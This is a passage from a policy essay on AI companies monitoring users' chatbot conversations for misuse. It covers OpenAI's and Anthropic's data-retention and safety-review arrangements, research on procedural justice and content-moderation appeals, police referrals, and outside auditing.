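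Zero data retention has some technical exceptions besides the one for possible CSAM. OpenAI's system can keep encrypted data from a prompt for up to 24 hours to speed up later requests. Anthropic temporarily stores hashed versions of prompts if the customer turns on a similar feature.

The company mainly loses the ability to connect one request with another. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy: someone asks about a weakness in a company's software, then in a later conversation asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. Each question could come from a security professional, but together they look more like preparation for an attack.

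For this reason, Anthropic narrowed its exemption in June 2026 with its 30-day rule. In a risk report that August, it wrote that it expected the decision to be unpopular and to endanger its business, "especially if competitors do not follow". OpenAI soon advertised an alternative, Private Safety Processing, in which automated systems look for patterns in stored content that OpenAI's staff can't read. Two weeks later Anthropic announced its own version, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards.

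OpenAI can also narrow its exemption by withdrawing zero retention from a particular customer for particular models, after written notice. Under what it calls Private Retention, it can then store the content in encrypted logs without human review. Under what it calls Safety Retention, it can instead store flagged content and have people read it, if it considers this reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks.

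| Arrangement | Where the content is stored | Who can read flagged content |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary zero retention | Nowhere, with the exceptions above | Nobody, except for possible CSAM |
| Anthropic's default for its strongest models | With Anthropic or the cloud provider | Approved Anthropic reviewers |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, with customer storage and fully automated review | The customer's cloud account | The customer's staff |
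| OpenAI's zero retention with Private Safety Processing | Storage the customer controls | The customer's staff |
| OpenAI's Private Retention | OpenAI's servers, encrypted | Nobody at OpenAI, unless the law requires it |
| OpenAI's Safety Retention | OpenAI's servers, flagged content only | OpenAI's reviewers |

Business customers gained control over who reads their data, but they are still monitored just as much. Under ordinary zero retention, a bank could have each request checked and then discarded. Under either company's new system, software analyses the bank's requests together over time. Anthropic's system also shifts work to the bank, which needs its own staff to deal with the alerts, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out.

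That arrangement works well when the customer wants to catch whoever is misusing the AI. If a thief steals an employee's password and uses Claude to plan a cyberattack, the bank has good reason to investigate. It works badly if the customer is a front for criminals, because the alert goes to the people it is about. OpenAI reduces this risk by receiving each alert's category and severity, but not the conversation, and can use them to decide whether to restrict the customer. A customer who appeals can choose to share the conversation. In its announcement, Anthropic describes sending flags directly to the customer but doesn't explain how it would deal with a customer who ignored them.

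OpenAI doesn't offer zero retention for ordinary ChatGPT accounts, even paid ones. A large bank can refuse to use a model until its maker changes the terms, and more than 100 businesses helped Anthropic design its new system. Someone who asks ChatGPT about a miscarriage may have more to fear from a stored conversation but doesn't have that kind of bargaining power.

### Whether explanations change people's minds

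Better privacy protection should make monitoring more acceptable if people understand it and believe it works. The most relevant experiments concern differential privacy, and none tested monitoring by an AI company.

In *Towards Effective Differential Privacy Communication* (2020), Aiping Xiong and colleagues asked people whether they would share information with a health app, and varied the description of how their data would be protected. In one version, the app added noise before the data left the person's device. In a weaker version, the company added noise only after collecting the data. When the descriptions explained what the protection meant for the user rather than how the technique worked, participants understood them better. They were also more willing to share under the stronger version. An AI company may therefore gain more from saying "our staff can't read this, even if a court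 orders them to" than from explaining attestation, provided the statement is true.

Rachel Cummings, Gabriel Kaptchuk and Elissa Redmiles surveyed 2,424 people for *"I need a better description"* (2021). Respondents were more willing to share data when a leak was less likely. But the descriptions that companies and other organisations used gave people inconsistent and sometimes misleading expectations. An explanation can therefore make people more willing to share data by leading them to expect more protection than they get.

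Both studies asked people to share data for a service or for statistics. Monitoring for misuse is harder to accept because the company may use what it finds against the person who supplied it. The experiment with 300 ChatGPT users and the German survey of scanning were closer to this kind of monitoring, and in both, such technical details changed approval very little.

Anthropic's business customers praised its new safeguards, but Anthropic chose which comments to publish, and those customers had helped design the system. They also have lawyers and security teams who can examine a contract. Most ChatGPT users would have to trust OpenAI's description of such a system or rely on experts, who may disagree, as they did over Apple's scanner.

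## Published rules, appeals and outside checks

Most ChatGPT users can't inspect the software that scans their messages, but they can judge how a company treats the people it flags. The social psychologist Tom Tyler developed the best-known theory of why that treatment matters. His book *Why People Obey the Law* (1990) draws on interviews with 1,575 Chicago residents, about half of whom gave a second interview a year later. Residents who thought the police and courts had used fair procedures were more likely to see these institutions as legitimate, even when they disliked the result. Those who saw them as legitimate were more likely to say they obeyed the law.

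Procedural justice theory holds that people accept an unwelcome decision more readily if they are heard, treated neutrally and respectfully, and given reasons. Suppose Anthropic bans a novelist because a classifier flagged a murder scene. The novelist may grudgingly accept the ban if a reviewer has read their explanation and can point to the rule they broke. If the ban comes without a reason, they may conclude that no one reviewed their case.

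Interviews can't show that fair procedure causes acceptance, because people who already trust the police may describe the same encounter more kindly.

### What the experiments found

A trial in Queensland tested the theory on drivers whom the police had no reason to suspect, so it is a fair comparison with software that scans everyone. Officers at a randomly chosen half of 60 roadside breath-testing operations followed a script that explained the purpose of the test and invited the driver's views. Drivers who heard the script rated the police as fairer. A later trial in Scotland found no such benefit, and some ratings got worse.

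*Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes* (Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues, 2022) reports the most informative experiment on online decisions. Each of 93 US Facebook users saw four decisions about posts that divided opinion, one each by a paid contractor, an algorithm, an expert panel and a jury of users. The experiment randomly varied whether Facebook had supposedly removed the post or left it up. Participants then answered five questions, including whether they trusted the process and whether Facebook should keep using it. Their answers added up to a legitimacy score between 5 and 25.

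Expert panels scored 1.81 points higher than algorithms and 1.68 points higher than juries. Their lead of 1.02 points over contractors could be due to chance. Agreement with the decision mattered more than any of these differences. Each step up on a five-point agreement scale raised the score by 1.87 points, so someone who strongly agreed with a decision would rate the process about 7.5 points higher than someone who strongly disagreed.

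The experiment also offers little support for the idea that a better process makes an unwelcome decision easier to accept. Agreement with the decision mattered about as much for experts, juries and algorithms as it did on average, whereas it would have mattered less for expert panels if they had that effect. But 93 people are too few to rule out a moderate effect, and they judged decisions about strangers' posts. The short descriptions also identified who had decided but gave no information about whether the person affected had received a hearing or reasons.

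At the end, participants compared the four processes directly.

| Process | Most trusted | Least trusted | Most impartial | Least impartial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid contractor | 14% | 35% | 9% | 46% |
| Algorithm | 30% | 34% | 51% | 13% |
| Expert panel | 41% | 9% | 28% | 8% |
| Jury of users | 28% | 27% | 18% | 36% |

AI companies mostly rely on software and individual reviewers, which most closely resemble the two processes that the largest numbers of participants trusted least. Having more than one person decide serious cases would be an inexpensive improvement, since 42% of participants thought groups could be more trustworthy or impartial than a single moderator.

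Appeals did worse than the theory predicts in *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants*, where Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios tested several forms of appeal against automated moderation. Compared with having no appeal, none of them made users feel more in control, see the decision as fairer, or see the system as more accountable or trustworthy. In their appeals, people disputed the decision, but many also objected to automation, inconsistent enforcement or moderation itself, which an appeal about one post can't resolve.

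Smaller changes have had some effect. *Incorporating Procedural Fairness in Flag Submissions on Social Media Platforms* (2024) randomly assigned 2,936 people to 54 versions of a form for reporting posts. Participants found the process more transparent when the form showed the community's rules, and felt they had more of a voice when it included a text box. But these participants were reporting other people, and someone who has lost their account may care less about a text box than about getting the account back.

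The right response may also depend on the offence. *Content Moderation Justice and Fairness on Social Media* (2024) describes an experiment in which people found responses meant to educate rather than punish fairer when the rule-breaking was legal than when it was illegal. A novelist who breaks a content rule might therefore expect an explanation and a second chance, but few people would want the same leniency for someone who uploads abuse images.

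These results suggest that good procedure makes people somewhat more willing to accept monitoring, but won't persuade them to accept monitoring whose purpose they reject. An appeal that restores a wrongly closed account still helps its owner, even if it doesn't change anyone's opinion of the company.

### Before a flag

The first step is to tell people about monitoring before they type anything sensitive. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all disclose human review in their policies, which few people read. A short notice beside the text box would reach more users, although it might also make some of them share less.

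A company can publish its criteria for warning users, banning them or referring them to the police. OpenAI partly does this by publishing its "imminent and credible risk" standard for referrals. Anthropic's policies allow disclosure to prevent serious harm, but *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* points out that the policies don't explain who decides, how quickly, or by what threshold.

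The San Francisco referral shows why those details matter. On a Friday afternoon in August 2026, a user told Claude that he had bought a rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as his target. Anthropic notified the police at 9 a.m. the following Tuesday and banned the account. The user later said he had been joking, and by early September the police had not arrested him. Anthropic called this its "safeguards process working as intended". Without a published process, outsiders can't tell whether the delay of nearly four days came from a queue, a careful review, or a judgement that the threat wasn't urgent. The threat was also against the company's own chief executive, which is a good reason to have someone independent check the decision afterwards.

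In *AI Accomplices?*, Susan Ariel Aaronson and Michael Moreno looked for published rules of this kind by examining what Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese company Baidu tell the public about their approach to violent content. The Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, published the paper on 23 November 2026. The subtitle of an accompanying research page, "The Illusion of AI Responsibility", suggests that the verdict is critical. An earlier companion paper, *Do Chatbot Developers Act Responsibly toward their Users?*, compared the websites of OpenAI, Google, xAI and DeepSeek with their technical documents and their chatbots' answers. It concluded that OpenAI did not appear to put users' rights and welfare first.

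Research of this kind can show that a company has failed to explain itself, but not how its reviewers behave. A company might publish little and review cases carefully, or publish a detailed policy that its staff ignore. Comparing companies is also complicated because Meta has released models that people can run on their own computers, where it cannot detect most breaches of its rules.

A chatbot's own account of the rules is even weaker evidence. Meta set up the Oversight Board to review its moderation decisions, and the board now evaluates AI models too. Its *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026) warns that models often give confident explanations of their behaviour that provide only clues to the real causes. A banned user who asks the chatbot what went wrong may likewise get a plausible answer unrelated to the actual reason, so the company has to supply the explanation from its own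 records.

### Whether published rules help people evade them

Companies have a reasonable argument for keeping some details secret. If OpenAI announced that three flagged messages in a day triggered a review, a fraud gang would stop at two. If a company published its classifier, attackers could test messages in private and reword them until they passed.

An AI company could explain what kind of danger justifies a call to the police without revealing what its classifier looks for. Tax authorities similarly publish the law on deductions but keep secret the formula that selects returns for audit. OpenAI has already published its standard for referrals, and it is hard to see how that helps someone planning an attack, who already knows it would be safer not to describe the plan to a chatbot.

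A company can safely publish even a numerical threshold if users can't tell how close they are to it. Apple revealed that its scanner would act at 30 matches, but a phone's owner couldn't have learned which photos had matched, so an offender trying to stay below 30 would have had to guess the count.

Secrecy also harms innocent people. Some of the women who avoided asking chatbots about abortion imagined that certain words would trigger a flag. A clear statement that the company doesn't report such questions could reassure some of them, though not those who fear a subpoena. Companies therefore have a strong case for hiding detection methods and numerical triggers that people can test, but a weak case for hiding the standards themselves. An outside auditor could check the parts that stay secret.

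### After a flag

If a company bans someone, it can tell them straight away which rule they broke and which conversation was involved. The harder cases are people under investigation and people whom reviewers have cleared.

Immediate notice of a police referral could give a suspect time to act. Someone planning a shooting might bring it forward, and someone abusing a child might destroy evidence or threaten the child. A fraud gang would learn which of its accounts the company had found. US wiretap law deals with a similar problem by normally allowing up to 90 days after the surveillance ends to notify the people named in the order, and a judge can postpone this further. An AI company could likewise wait to tell a user about a referral until the police confirmed that notice was safe, but after a set deadline it would need a new reason to keep waiting.

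Notifying cleared users immediately would let attackers discover what triggers a review. It would also alarm many people about a matter already closed. A yearly summary, such as "reviewers opened two of your conversations this year and took no action", would be less useful to attackers.

An appeal should go to someone who didn't make the original decision and who can consider new evidence. The San Francisco father who lost his Google account had new evidence, the police finding, but got no hearing. A reviewer who only looks at the same photos again is likely to repeat the mistake.

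Anthropic received about 2,200 appeals a day in the first half of 2026, and having people review that many takes a lot of staff time. *AppealMod* (2023) tested a way to reduce this work in a Reddit community of more than 29 million users. The system asked randomly chosen banned users for more information before a moderator read their appeals. Many gave up, so moderators saw only 30% of the appeals in that group, yet they granted about as many as in the control group. If Anthropic got the same result, its staff would have about 660 appeals a day to read. But innocent people who find writing difficult may also give up, and *AppealMod* acknowledges that extra barriers can make a process seem less fair.

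Some mistakes come from the rule rather than from the person applying it. *Contestability For Content Moderation* (Vaccaro, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) describes how Facebook suspended the account of Lance Brown Eyes under a policy that required real names. Restoring one account doesn't protect the next person whose real name looks invented to a moderator. Participants in the study's design workshops wanted affected communities to have a say in the system as well as a way to appeal. An AI company could provide this by asking crime writers and security researchers to comment on a classifier before it starts flagging them.

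Deleting a flagged conversation once a reviewer clears it would limit what a hacker or a court could obtain. Google can keep reviewed conversations for years. Anthropic can do the same with flagged ones, and its policies don't explain what happens to those that reviewers clear. However, immediate deletion would also destroy any evidence that reviewers had missed something. If OpenAI had erased its records of the Tumbler Ridge account in June 2025, nobody could now examine the decision not to report it. As a compromise, companies could keep cleared conversations for a short fixed period, and keep a small random sample longer for auditors.

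### Figures and auditors

The figures companies publish are hard to compare because each company leaves out different things. Anthropic reports its bans, appeals and reversals, but the public learned of its two known police referrals from police records and journalists. OpenAI has published a referral total for one quarter. Its planned Community Safety Report will contain "meaningful findings", and Rijo notes that OpenAI will decide what counts as meaningful. OpenAI hasn't promised to publish how many chats ChatGPT ends automatically or how often its age prediction is wrong.

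Case studies fill some of the gap. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including fraud, cyberattacks and surveillance. These accounts are useful evidence of what monitoring can catch, but a company that selects its own cases has little reason to include users it banned by mistake.

A more informative report would follow cases from the first flag to what the police found, so that outsiders could work out the error rate at each stage. Companies might need to merge very small categories so that nobody could identify a person from them.

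An outside auditor could check whether those figures were true. OpenAI refers a little over 200 cases a quarter to the police, few enough for one auditor to read them all. Dismissed flags would be much harder to check. In the earlier invented example, reviewers dismissed about 990,000 flags, including 180 that belonged to people planning violence. An auditor who read 300 dismissed flags at random would have about a 5% chance of finding at least one of those mistakes, and would need to read about 16,500 to have a 95% chance. It would make more sense to sample mostly from the dismissed flags with the highest scores, while still checking some of the others.

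Auditors usually review decisions after the company has made them, but a judge can stop a search before it starts, which is why the European Parliament's negotiators want court approval for message scanning. A company can't wait for a hearing if someone says they are driving to a school with a gun, but it could wait for approval before searching a suspect's old conversations or using an existing classifier for a new purpose. Requiring approval for new purposes would do more to prevent function creep, because someone outside the company would have to approve any extension of the monitoring.

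### When good procedure protects a bad system

If fair treatment makes people more accepting, a company or government could use it to win acceptance for monitoring that shouldn't exist. A chatbot that reported users for criticising the government would be a tool of repression even if it had clear rules, polite reviewers and a prompt appeals service.

Psychologists have found that people can value being heard even when it changes nothing. In a 1990 experiment by Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley, students performed a task for which the experimenter set a target. Some could give their opinion before the experimenter chose it, others only afterwards, and the rest not at all. Students who spoke beforehand thought the procedure fairest, but even those who spoke too late to influence the target thought it fairer than did those who had no say. An appeals form could therefore improve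 a company's reputation even if nobody acted on the appeals.

Procedural justice can't fully answer this objection, because it explains why people accept authority, not whether they should. Independent checks answer part of it if the checker can examine the purpose of the monitoring as well as individual mistakes, and can order the company to stop monitoring. The Oversight Board has only some of this power. Meta must follow its rulings on individual posts unless doing so would break the law, but can reject its advice on policy. A similar board for chatbots could restore the novelist's account but not end the monitoring that led to the ban.

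Even a court with the power to refuse surveillance can fail as a check. The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court first approved the bulk collection of Americans' phone records in 2006. It met in secret and normally heard only from the government. The public learned of the programme through Snowden's leaks in 2013, and two years later a federal appeals court, which heard both sides in public, ruled that the law had never authorised it. An outside check on an AI company would be more convincing if someone were assigned to argue against the monitoring and the reasons for approving it were public.
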